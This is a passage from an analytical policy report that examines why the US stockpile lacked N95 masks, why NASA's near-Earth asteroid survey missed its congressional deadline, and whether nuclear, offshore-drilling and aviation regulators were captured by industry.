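| 1.7 billion N95s | $1 | 5 years | $340 million |

Keeping the 2006 reserve of masks full would have cost less than 4 percent of the budget, but meeting even the lower estimate of need would have taken most of it. Patel and colleagues therefore wrote that the stockpile could not be the only source of protective equipment. They wanted hospitals, distributors and states to hold reserves too, each buying a fifth of its target every year. According to Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*, D'Alessandro, who directed the CDC's laboratory for protective equipment, had called the number of disposable N95s needed "astronomical" and was looking at reusable ones. The Veterans Administration bought 180,000 of the reusable ones for its own staff.

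Besides replacing expiring vaccine, the stockpile had to store and eventually replace each new product that BARDA paid for through Project BioShield, which added to its yearly costs. For fiscal 2022, HHS estimated that the stockpile would need $1.8 billion to buy all the BARDA-supported products due to move into it and maintain what it already held. Congress provided $845 million.

### Did anthrax vaccine crowd out the masks?

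The Times attributed the mask shortage to spending on anthrax vaccine, and Kadlec partly agreed. Between the 2015 plan and the pandemic, Emergent sold the government nearly $1 billion of the vaccine. According to GAO, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile from fiscal 2015 to 2021, excluding Covid-19 relief money. Nearly three quarters of it went to anthrax and smallpox products, and 0.1 percent to protective equipment.

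But masks would have needed very little of that money. At the assumed price, 50 million N95s would have cost as much as 1.8 million doses of the vaccine, or a fifth of one year's order. The stockpile could have afforded masks as well as the vaccine, but buying the vaccine kept the budget tight enough that a product with the lowest priority received no funding.

Even if the stockpile had bought less vaccine, it might still have lacked the recommended masks. GAO found that in 2021 it still held less than the recommended quantity of most products, and one ASPR official said that filling every gap would cost billions of dollars more a year. A PHEMCE budget report describes the 2015 proposal to hold less anthrax vaccine as a way to meet budget constraints, so some of the savings would probably have gone to existing shortfalls. Unless officials had given masks a higher priority, any remaining money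 would have gone to other products first.

Emergent's lobbying therefore affected masks only indirectly. The Times describes the company lobbying for vaccine orders before the pandemic, but not against masks, and the company said it wanted more federal spending on every threat. The conflict between its interests and mask purchases became more open afterwards, when some members of Congress proposed larger reserves of masks and ventilators. A trade group led in part by Emergent's top lobbyist warned that such purchases could use up limited funds and endanger companies working on anthrax and smallpox.

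GAO's figures also suggest dependence on a supplier. The 2016 review listed five products that the government should keep buying so that their factories would stay open. One manufacturer made four of them, all for anthrax or smallpox, and HHS spent $1.7 billion on those four between fiscal 2015 and 2021. GAO doesn't name the company, but the description fits Emergent. More than a third of the product budget therefore went to purchases meant partly to keep factories open.

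### Did Congress provide too little money?

HHS OIG concluded that the stockpile's funding had not kept up with its duties. Congress had set the stockpile up to respond to chemical and biological attacks, then added antiviral drugs for influenza, mobile medical stations, hurricane supplies and equipment for Ebola. Its budget declined overall between 2010 and 2017. A working group of two HHS advisory bodies had warned in 2013 that the gap between its duties and its funding would widen.

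However, GAO found that Congress had provided at least as much as the president requested in most years since fiscal 2009. Much of the shortfall therefore arose before the budget reached Congress. Stockpile officials told HHS OIG that when the stockpile was part of the CDC, they could not ask for more money without cutting other CDC programmes. ASPR officials told GAO that requests had to fit the priorities of HHS and the president. Kadlec says the White House refused him money for masks.

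Of the two auditors, HHS OIG recommended that ASPR seek a larger budget, among other things, while GAO recommended that it rank the gaps in the stockpile, estimate the cost of closing them and inform Congress. Until then, ASPR had listed every gap without ranking them, assumed unlimited money and never worked out what meeting all the targets would cost. GAO's advice seems the more useful starting point, because a larger budget spent with the same priorities could have gone entirely to products other than masks.

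### Was the stockpile built for terrorism?

Since 2002 the law has required HHS to prepare for "a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency", which plainly includes a pandemic, so the law was not the obstacle. The plans were narrower. PHEMCE's last strategy before Covid-19, for 2017 and 2018, listed purchases against anthrax, smallpox, influenza, chemical weapons, radiation and a group of bacteria called *Burkholderia*. It listed no specific purchases of protective equipment, although influenza was one of the threats.

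This explanation fits the dates better than the others. The preference for products that hospitals could not buy for themselves suited a reserve meant for terrorist attacks. It remained as the stockpile took on pandemics, which explains why emergency money bought masks in 2006 but the ordinary budget did not replace them after 2009. This was partly drift, because the rule stayed the same while the stockpile's purpose grew. But experts noticed the problem in 2010 and again in 2015, and from then on officials chose each year to leave masks until last.

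Officials could defend choosing anthrax vaccine over masks. If an anthrax attack had come in 2018, nobody could have made a new supply of vaccine in time, whereas mask factories already existed. There was also no agreement that the stockpile should do more. The National Academies held a workshop on the stockpile in 2016 at HHS's request, and GAO reports that participants thought its role was already broad and might need a clearer focus. The National Academies did not formally recommend this. The advice could also be read as support for leaving masks to the market.

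### Did moving the stockpile from the CDC to ASPR cause the shortage?

HHS transferred the stockpile from the CDC on 1 October 2018, nine years after its mask supply ran down, so the move cannot have caused the shortage. The stockpile's budget rose slightly afterwards, which supports officials' claim that other CDC programmes had held its funding back.

The move did make the response clumsier. ASPR had no plan for absorbing the stockpile, and when HHS OIG asked for one, staff said they had never seen one. Two years later, stockpile workers were still switching between the two agencies' computer systems. During the pandemic, they had to spend time explaining to ASPR colleagues how they allocated supplies. On 19 March 2020, the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of the response, and communication with the states broke down.

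ASPR also stopped the annual reviews, assigning nobody to complete those for 2017, 2018 and 2019. It began reorganising PHEMCE in 2017, partly because members thought decisions took too long, and PHEMCE did not meet from 2018 to 2020. HHS OIG blames the missing reviews for part of the shortage, reasoning that without them officials could not identify the supplies the stockpile needed.

The suspension of the reviews probably did not cause the mask shortage. Reviews guide purchases three years ahead, so the first missing one would have applied to fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, three months before the pandemic. The government had also approved the mask plan in 2015, so it did not need another review to know that masks were missing. The suspension did more damage later. ASPR's staff wrote the 2020 and 2021 reviews themselves, and CDC officials told GAO that some recommended quantities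 had changed without a clear reason.

### The stockpile since 2021

Emergency money refilled the stockpile, as it had in 2006. In fiscal 2020 and 2021 HHS committed $6.1 billion of Covid-19 relief to stockpile supplies, including about $5.5 billion for ventilators and protective equipment. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, more than twice its goal of 300 million, even though it had begun giving 400 million to the public in January. The number of ventilators rose from 19,000 to 158,000.

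The new stock also added fixed costs. In 2022 ASPR expected to pay a contractor $111 million a year to store and maintain the ventilators, which was 13 percent of that year's regular budget. One official said that only two people in the relevant branch were experts in protective equipment. ASPR also lacked the legal authority to sell masks to hospitals before they expired and use the proceeds to buy new ones, and it had asked for the law to be changed.

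Congress tightened the rules before the pandemic with a 2019 act that wrote PHEMCE into law and required the annual reviews to cover such things as manufacturing capacity and how states would distribute each product. The act also required ASPR to consider products equally whether or not BARDA had funded them. The 2020 and 2021 reviews met few of the new requirements, and ASPR was still using procedures from 2014. ASPR relaunched PHEMCE in February 2022.

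In January 2022 GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its High Risk List, which alerts Congress to programmes in serious need of reform, partly because of how HHS managed countermeasures. It was still on the list in May 2024. By then, according to GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Coordination Challenges*, HHS had not updated the stockpile's main guidance document for ten years, so the document did not reflect that ASPR was in charge. During Covid-19 and the mpox outbreak, some states did not know whom to ask for supplies.

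Long-term plans have changed with administrations. The first Trump administration drafted a modernisation strategy called SNS 2.0, which ASPR put on hold after President Biden took office. ASPR also cancelled a plan to store raw drug ingredients and began work on a different strategy. This was a small case of coalitional drift, although the new leaders also wanted a broader stockpile.

Day-to-day management of the stockpile looks better. HHS OIG's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2025) reported satisfactory security and record-keeping at one storage site. A separate audit of another site found good security but some inventory discrepancies. According to ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*, the stockpile sent out more than a million vials of mpox vaccine between 2022 and 2025 and provided protective equipment during the bird flu outbreak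 of 2024 and 2025.

There has been less visible progress on the inspector general's larger recommendations from 2023, which included a strategic plan for the stockpile, a larger budget and less reliance on foreign suppliers. ASPR said it had set up an office for supply chains, but in April 2026 a government website still listed all six of the inspector general's recommendations as open. An open recommendation can mean that an agency has done nothing, or only that the auditors have not yet accepted its evidence.

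Masks with a five-year shelf life that arrived in late 2020 would have begun to expire in late 2025. Emergency money paid for the first batch, but ASPR would have to replace about 60 million N95s a year to keep 300 million in stock.

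## Why is the asteroid survey far behind the deadline Congress set?

NASA's asteroid survey had one clear target, whereas the stockpile's managers had to choose among many threats and for years had no ranking of the gaps. In the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, Congress set NASA the goal of finding, tracking and cataloguing 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object 140 metres across would hit with the energy of about 150 million tons of TNT, enough to devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline, and by early 2026 it had found fewer than half of these objects.

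### The earlier goal that NASA met

In 1994 pieces of a comet struck Jupiter, some leaving marks larger than Earth. That year a House committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide that cross Earth's path. NASA set up a programme office in 1998, when astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids that size, roughly 20 percent of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). By 2013 NASA had found 95 percent of the estimated 1,000, according to *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (Physics Today, 2013).

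Much of this success was due to the asteroids' size. Asteroids shine by reflected sunlight, so a one-kilometre asteroid is about 51 times as bright (the square of 1,000 ÷ 140) as a 140-metre one at the same distance and with the same kind of surface. Telescopes can therefore see it from much farther away. There are also far fewer large asteroids, perhaps 920 of one kilometre or more, compared with about 25,000 of 140 metres or more. NASA did most of this work on about $4 million a year.

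NASA is finding the remaining one-kilometre asteroids slowly. Its count rose only from 862 in July 2014 to 874 about eleven years later, although the agency estimates that about 50 are still undiscovered.

### What the percentages measure

Completeness is the number of objects found divided by the estimated total. Nobody can count the total directly, so NASA counts the asteroids in part of the sky and scales up. The number found is also uncertain near the 140-metre threshold, because visible-light telescopes measure brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

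The published figures suggest very fast progress. Charles Bolden, then NASA's administrator, told Congress in 2013 that the agency had found about 10 percent of the target asteroids, and NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) gave the same share. At a House hearing in May 2025, the subcommittee's chairman cited an estimate of 44 percent from the previous September, according to Inside Outer Space. An undated NASA page, probably from mid-2025, lists 11,373 found and about 14,000 still to find, or 45 percent. The newest count is 11,493, or 46 percent of 25,000, and comes from Particle.news' *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked*, an aggregator's summary of a February 2026 meeting. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, told the same meeting "about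 40%", which seems to be a loose rounding.

Bolden used an estimated total of 13,000 to 20,000 objects, while the recent figures assume about 25,000. A larger total makes the share found smaller, so this difference cannot explain the rise from 10 to 45 percent. In its 2025 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General restated the 2014 share as 24 percent, and the yearly discoveries support this. Twenty-four percent of 25,000 is 6,000 objects, and adding about 500 a year gives roughly the mid-2025 count. If NASA had found only 2,000 by 2014, telescopes would have needed to find about 870 a year since then, far more than they did.

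So the older figure was probably too low, and the survey has gone from about 24 percent to 46 percent in a little over eleven years. Other published percentages cover different size ranges. EarthSky, for instance, says astronomers have found about 30 percent of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide.

### How long the rest would take

Ninety percent of 25,000 is 22,500, so astronomers need to find about 11,000 more. Ground telescopes found nearly 500 objects of this size in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. At 400 a year, finding those 11,000 would take another 28 years, until about 2053.

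That is probably too optimistic, because the objects left are the harder ones. Ground telescopes also struggle to see anything close to the Sun. Amy Mainzer, the scientist who leads NASA's new asteroid telescope, said that dark objects make up 35 to 40 percent of the population, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. Suppose instead that telescopes find the same fraction of the remaining objects every year. Then:

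years = (undiscovered now ÷ found per year) × ln(undiscovered now ÷ undiscovered at the goal)

With 13,500 asteroids undiscovered now and 2,500 at the goal, the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 1.69. Surveys now find one-kilometre asteroids slowly, which suggests that assuming discoveries slow as fewer asteroids remain is closer to the truth than assuming a steady pace.

| Objects found in the first year | Years to 90 percent at a steady pace | Years if the pace falls as fewer remain |
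|---|---|---|
| 400 (the 2024 pace) | 28 | 57 |
| 500 (the 2014 pace) | 22 | 46 |
| 800 | 14 | 28 |
| 1,200 | 9 | 19 |

The current pace may even be below 400 a year. The two newest counts of objects of 140 metres or more differ by only 120. Between them, the number of known asteroids of all sizes rose from 38,893 to about 40,792, the figure in the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026). At the rate astronomers find asteroids, that increase took at least seven months, which implies about 200 objects of 140 metres or more a year. This is weak evidence, because one count is undated and the other is second-hand.

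Two new telescopes should speed up the search. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will survey the southern sky for ten years. NEO Surveyor, NASA's space telescope, will detect the heat of asteroids, so it can find dark ones and measure their size more accurately. NASA requires NEO Surveyor to complete two-thirds of its survey within five years and hopes to reach 90 percent in twelve. If it launches in September 2027, those periods would end in late 2032 and late 2039. To reach 90 percent by late 2039, the telescopes together would have to find about 860 objects a year on average, roughly double the 2024 pace.

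NASA defines those goals for "potentially hazardous" asteroids, whose orbits come within about 7.4 million kilometres of Earth's. Congress's target covers all near-Earth objects of the same size, so NASA could meet the telescope's goals before it meets that target.

Rubin's separate contribution is harder to estimate. The inspector general expects the two telescopes to increase detections tenfold, but that figure covers asteroids of every size. If it applied to those over 140 metres, NASA would reach 90 percent in three to six years, which contradicts NEO Surveyor's twelve-year goal. If Rubin alone doubled the present pace, NASA would need 14 to 28 years, according to the table. These figures show how much depends on Rubin, but they are not a forecast.

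### One executive and a loose set of projects

Congress set its target in December 2005, but the search budget stayed at about $4 million a year until 2009. It rose to about $20 million in 2011 and $40 million in 2014. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that NASA would miss the 2020 deadline for lack of money. It said NASA could finish by 2030 with a space telescope and ground telescopes working together if speed mattered most, or with large ground telescopes alone if saving money did. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Bolden told Congress that year that NASA would not reach 90 percent before 2030 at existing budgets.

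A 2014 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the programme's management had not improved as its funding grew. A single executive at NASA headquarters, with no staff, oversaw 64 grants, contracts and orders. The programme had no milestones or cost estimates, so its managers could not say how much money they needed or when they would reach the goal. The executive also chose the experts who reviewed proposals, recommended the winners and monitored the work. He told auditors that his superiors had never departed from his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud but warned of the risk. They also criticised a five-year, $6.5 million award to an older telescope programme whose ability to find asteroids had fallen steeply.

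NASA responded by creating the planetary defence office in 2016 and signing agreements with four other federal agencies. But in 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General judged that the staffing problem largely remained. Besides the one full-time official, several people worked part-time, adding up to about three full-time posts. They were responsible for much of a plan with 42 action items, and some NASA offices did not know they had been given tasks under it. The search programme's budget had barely grown since 2014, so inflation had reduced what it could buy.

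NASA's policy office drafted an assessment of this problem in July 2023 but never released it because the office expected objections from senior managers. NASA closed the policy office in March 2025. The planetary defence office wrote its own proposals in September 2023, including a more senior rank for its head, and discussed them with managers the following March. By January 2025 nothing had changed. One official said that other posts were ahead in the queue for promotion.

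### A telescope in a science budget

The inspector general's 2025 audit traces NEO Surveyor to a concept study in August 2016, but the project spent years waiting for money. NASA's science directorate mostly pays for missions that explore the solar system or answer research questions. It relies heavily on decadal surveys, in which scientists convened by the National Academies agree on research priorities for the next ten years. A telescope that counts dangerous asteroids does badly in this process, even if it is useful. The National Academies acknowledged this disadvantage in 2019, and their planetary science survey first included planetary defence in its 2023 to 2032 edition.

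In December 2020 NASA postponed the review that would have let the project move on to preliminary design, a week after saying it intended to proceed (Dreier 2020, *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission*). NASA said it needed to assess the effects of Covid-19 on its planetary science budget and the mission's lifetime cost. Dreier works for The Planetary Society, which campaigns for the telescope, but the project's history supports his complaint about the delay. By then the project had spent more than five years in the first phase of development, and he knew of few missions, if any, that had spent so long there.

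The project passed the review in May 2021, when NASA estimated that it would cost $896 million to $991 million and launch in the first half of 2026. For fiscal 2023 it needed $174.2 million and received $90 million. NASA had to replan the mission, and in November 2022 it committed to a cost of $1.6 billion and a launch no later than June 2028. The inspector general attributes the higher cost and the delay to funding constraints.

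Since then the project has kept to its new schedule, though with little money in reserve. Its large sunshade arrived early, in May 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026). A NASA update in late October (2026) gave no launch date. Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* reports that the launch will be no earlier than September 2027, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* also gives that month.

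### Why this is a different kind of failure

Capture does not explain the delay, because no supplier gained from a slow survey the way Emergent gained from anthrax vaccine orders. The delays added $136 million to NEO Surveyor's contracts with the Space Dynamics Laboratory and BAE Systems, but the auditors traced the delays to NASA's budget, and nothing suggests that the firms wanted them.

Planetary scientists are the closest thing to an outside interest group here, and their rankings steered money towards other missions. But they gave their advice openly and at NASA's request, and there is no sign that they meant to weaken the asteroid survey. The case for cultural capture is somewhat stronger, because the managers shared the scientists' view of what counted as good work. However, the scientists included planetary defence in their most recent decadal survey.

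NASA's dependence on outside bodies has contributed to the delay, but it is not the main cause. Ground telescopes have found 97 percent of the known objects over 140 metres, and the equipment NASA uses for its surveys is on average more than 21 years old. One observatory in Hawaii needs two new cameras, and another in Arizona expects many of its small staff to retire soon. *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025) attributes the missed goal to a lack of telescopes sensitive enough to see faint, distant asteroids. NASA knew it needed a space telescope, which experts had been recommending since 2010.

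The best explanation is that Congress gave NASA the duty without enough money to carry it out, and NASA put no strong manager or office in charge of it. NASA had a precise target but a budget that did not change for four years. BioShield had the opposite problem, with $5.6 billion in advance but no ranking of threats. Bureaucratic drift played some part, since NASA's science managers favoured the exploration they knew best, but NASA had never fully taken on the survey in the first place.

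For example, no agency is responsible for replacing the radars that astronomers use to pin down asteroid orbits. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020, and the best remaining antenna, a smaller one at Goldstone in California, is due to be out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. A 2023 study proposed a new national radar. NASA does not build ground facilities, and the National Science Foundation builds them but not for planetary defence. By mid-2025, neither agency had acted on the proposal.

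Because the survey's progress is public, everyone could see that it was failing, and this helped, though slowly. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for money to finish the survey. A 2022 law required NASA to give the NEO Surveyor telescope priority and to report every year until the survey reaches its goal, and that November NASA committed funds to the telescope. But NASA's budget projections show planetary defence funding falling sharply after the telescope is built, with no further mission planned.

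### DART and asteroid 2024 YR4

One of the planetary defence office's two clear successes in the meantime was a test of deflecting an asteroid. A 2010 National Research Council report had suggested testing ways to do this in space if there was enough money, as A'Hearn, who worked on the report, told Congress. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, at about 14,000 miles an hour. The collision changed Dimorphos's orbit, the first demonstration that this method works.

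Unlike the survey, DART had one spacecraft, one launch date and a result that NASA could measure. But it does not make up for the slow survey, because NASA chose an asteroid it had already found and cannot deflect one it does not know about. Officials said in February 2026 that NASA also had no spacecraft ready to repeat the test on a real threat.

The second success was a false alarm that NASA handled well. In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about the size of a 15-storey building (Fox 2025, *Statement of Dr. Nicola J. Fox*). By the end of January, astronomers had calculated a 1 percent chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. That triggered a procedure NASA did not have in 2014, and the agency warned the rest of the government and the United Nations. Further observations in February reduced the estimated risk to almost zero.

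NASA's acting administrator held a meeting with other agencies, where some officials were so new that they needed the situation explained. Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress that the warning had "wrung out some of the kinks", The Space Review reported. The asteroid was too small to count towards the 140-metre goal, so its discovery is little evidence of the survey's progress. It does show that the warning system works when a telescope finds an object in time. But in July 2019, astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide only on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit.

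### Was slow progress reasonable?

The strongest defence of NASA is that the risk in any one year is small. According to the 2014 audit, an asteroid of 140 metres or more hits Earth about once every 5,000 years. If NASA reaches 90 percent in 2040 rather than 2020, the chance of such a strike during the delay is about 0.4 percent. Undiscovered asteroids account for roughly half of that risk, or about 1 in 500. Many of those strikes would be in the ocean or far from any city. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) that she was less worried about this "low though consequential risk" than about other long-term harms.

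NASA also dealt with the worst danger first. An asteroid wider than a kilometre could affect the whole planet, and one strikes about once in a million years. With 95 percent of those found, an unknown one should hit about once in 20 million years. By this reasoning, spending $4 million a year on the largest asteroids was good value, and there was no hurry to find the rest.

But some of the remaining asteroids are wide enough to cause damage far beyond one region. NASA estimates that asteroids over 600 metres, which could have some global effects, hit about once every 70,000 years. The yearly odds also understate the importance of finding asteroids early, because deflecting one takes years of preparation. If an undiscovered asteroid is due to hit in 2045, finding it in 2028 might leave time to build a spacecraft to deflect it, while finding it in 2043 might leave time only to evacuate people.

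The low risk could justify a cheap, slow survey, but not the way NASA paid for this one. If NEO Surveyor's full cost were spread over ten years, each year's share would be about 2 percent of the $7.25 billion that Congress gave NASA's science programmes for fiscal 2026. Underfunding the telescope in its early years added about $600 million to its cost and delayed the launch by up to two years.

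## Do regulators of hazardous industries fail in the same ways?

BioShield and the stockpile bought products and NASA's asteroid office ran a search, but a public body that tests or licenses private firms' products examines something that a company has built, wants to sell and understands better than anyone else. It therefore resembles a regulator more than a buyer of vaccines. Emergent gained when the government bought more, whereas a regulated firm usually gains when the government does less, for instance by postponing a rule or skipping a check. A regulator also cannot protect itself by finding a second supplier, because only the company that built a product, such as a Boeing aircraft, can fully explain it.

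Official inquiries have examined three regulators of hazardous industries in detail: Japan's nuclear regulator, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors lost their cooling, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission that interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and the regulator a typical example of regulatory capture.

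The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, NISA lacked the expertise to do its job and let the companies apply many rules voluntarily. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body, left measures against severe accidents to the companies because of their "technical competency".

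NISA told power companies that they need not plan for a station blackout, a total loss of power at a plant, because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. The commission obtained evidence of this only by using its legal powers, after NISA had failed to answer several requests. NISA also accepted a method for estimating tsunami heights without checking it, although the companies had been improperly involved in choosing it.

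The plant's operator, TEPCO, put off complying with stricter earthquake guidelines that came out in 2006. NISA had told the companies to check their reactors against the guidelines by June 2009. TEPCO's early checks showed that many parts of the plant needed strengthening, and it decided internally to move the deadline to January 2016. NISA knew the work was necessary and allowed the delay. By the day of the earthquake, TEPCO had reinforced nothing on the three oldest reactors.

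NISA's lack of expertise does not explain all of this. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power. The commission blames their motives as well as their ignorance. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt the operation of its reactors and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA had assured the public that nuclear power was safe, and new rules would have suggested that it was not. NISA published nothing about its tsunami evaluations and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not object.

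TEPCO blamed the tsunami and said that, as far as it could confirm, the earthquake had not damaged key safety equipment. The commission considered this an attempt to avoid responsibility, but it could not determine whether the earthquake had damaged the equipment because the reactors were too radioactive to inspect.

The commission's chairman offered another explanation in his preface, calling the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blaming habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, presented this as the main finding in *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* and reported that the commission had singled out no organisation. But the body of the report describes particular decisions by TEPCO and NISA, and blames collusion between them and the government. Those decisions are better evidence than a theory of national character, which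 would be hard to test. The exact wording needs some caution because the English summary is an unofficial translation of selected parts of the Japanese report.

### The agency that earned money from drilling

On 20 April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, regulated the well.

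The department had created MMS in 1982 after a commission found that its predecessor could not manage collecting royalties, the government's share of the value of the oil. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes three competing aims: to develop offshore oil and gas, to collect the revenue, and to make sure companies drilled responsibly. The agency leased the seabed to companies, took the government's share in cash or in oil that it sold, and policed their drilling. A safety rule that slowed drilling would therefore have slowed the agency's other work.

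Even without corruption, the conflict could weaken safety, because officials who did their other two jobs well made it harder to regulate safety. Presidents also wanted more oil. After 2001 the Bush administration reduced royalties to encourage drilling in the Gulf and added few safety rules, even though reports prepared for MMS had repeatedly warned about blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well when it runs out of control.

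There was also some corruption. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that nearly a third of the staff in the office that sold the government's oil had accepted gifts from oil companies. In May 2010 the acting inspector general reported that an inspector in Louisiana had checked one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. Neither case involved the well that blew out.

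*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* called the spill a direct result of MMS's failure. Brian's watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, had published five critical reports on MMS since 1995. These reports dealt mainly with lost royalties, so they show that oversight was weak but not how it affected drilling safety.

The presidential commission on the spill put more weight on the companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Safety is not proprietary* calls for better government oversight but describes a change in the industry's own safety culture as "most crucial". *A failure of management*, by the campaign group Oil Change International, quotes the commission's conclusion that most of the mistakes at the well came from "a failure of management". A better regulator might therefore not have prevented the blowout, but this does not clear MMS, since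 part of a safety regulator's job is to catch bad management.

BP, which owned most of the well, published its own investigation in September 2010 and divided the blame among several companies. The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, accepted that the agency's missions conflicted, and the government broke up the agency a month after the spill began.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The FAA must approve the design of every new American airliner, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside government. It has done this for more than 50 years because manufacturers' engineers know their products best. Most of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and several reviews by the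 Transportation Department's inspector general.

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Until the mid-2000s the FAA appointed individual engineers, often company employees, as its representatives, and each had a regular contact at the agency. A new system, created in 2005, let experienced manufacturers choose and manage the representatives themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and their managers passed their questions to the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, or one engineer for every 62 representatives.

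The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA was supposed to review new or safety-critical designs itself, so how a company described a design could affect who checked it.

According to notes from a June 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed. Boeing later said its team had only decided to keep using the name MCAS, but House staff pointed out that this decision applied to internal use.

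In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had noticed the dangers. In 2015 one asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 one asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, which he called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. None of the representatives appears to have told the FAA. No rule required them to, and their colleagues had explained away some of the concerns.

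Pressure from Boeing may also have kept the representatives quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two managers of the 737 MAX programme told the House staff that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

The inspector general had warned about the system before the crashes. He found that the FAA had not trained its engineers properly for their new oversight role. In 2015 he reported that the FAA had no sound way to work out how many staff it needed, and that the agency's findings often concerned paperwork errors rather than serious risks. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the certification, that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own compliance correctly.

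Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The House staff accepted that some failures to inform the FAA had broken no rule, but concluded that the rules were flawed. The FAA told reporters that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" and that it welcomed the scrutiny, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

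### Were these regulators captured?

Two of the inquiries used the word "capture", but Carpenter and Moss's test separates the cases more clearly.

| Regulator | Account of the public interest | Departure from it | Industry's action | Was it capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | The 2006 earthquake guidelines | Let a 2009 deadline slip to 2016 | TEPCO's delays; lobbying by the power companies | Yes, with help from the government |
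| MMS | Unclear, because the agency had three aims | Few new safety rules | Gifts and a job offer, unconnected to the well | Not shown |
| FAA | Its practice of checking new and critical designs itself | Delegated MCAS safety documents to Boeing | Boeing played down how new MCAS was | Only in part |

The Japanese case is the strongest. In 2010 the regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents, and the companies lobbied hard to delay them. This conflict makes it easier to separate the industry's influence from the government's own support for nuclear power. But the accident came only months later, so the rules might not have been in force in time even without the lobbying. TEPCO's delay in strengthening the plant mattered over a longer period.

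Whether the FAA case counts as capture depends on how we treat concealment. A company that hides a danger from its regulator turns the outcome in its own favour, which may meet the definition. But an agency that does not know about the danger has not changed its view of what the public needs. An international panel that reviewed the certification thought FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. So contractor dependence explains the MCAS failure better, because the FAA could not judge the work without information that Boeing controlled.

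The better evidence of capture at the FAA concerns other decisions. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787, and House staff say the managers did so at Boeing's request. Neither issue caused the crashes. The growth of delegation is harder to classify as capture. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on certification, and representatives of the FAA and Boeing co-chaired the committee that advised the agency. The committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. The industry had a lot of influence, but that influence was open, and Congress had asked for the industry's advice.

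### What research finds about the revolving door

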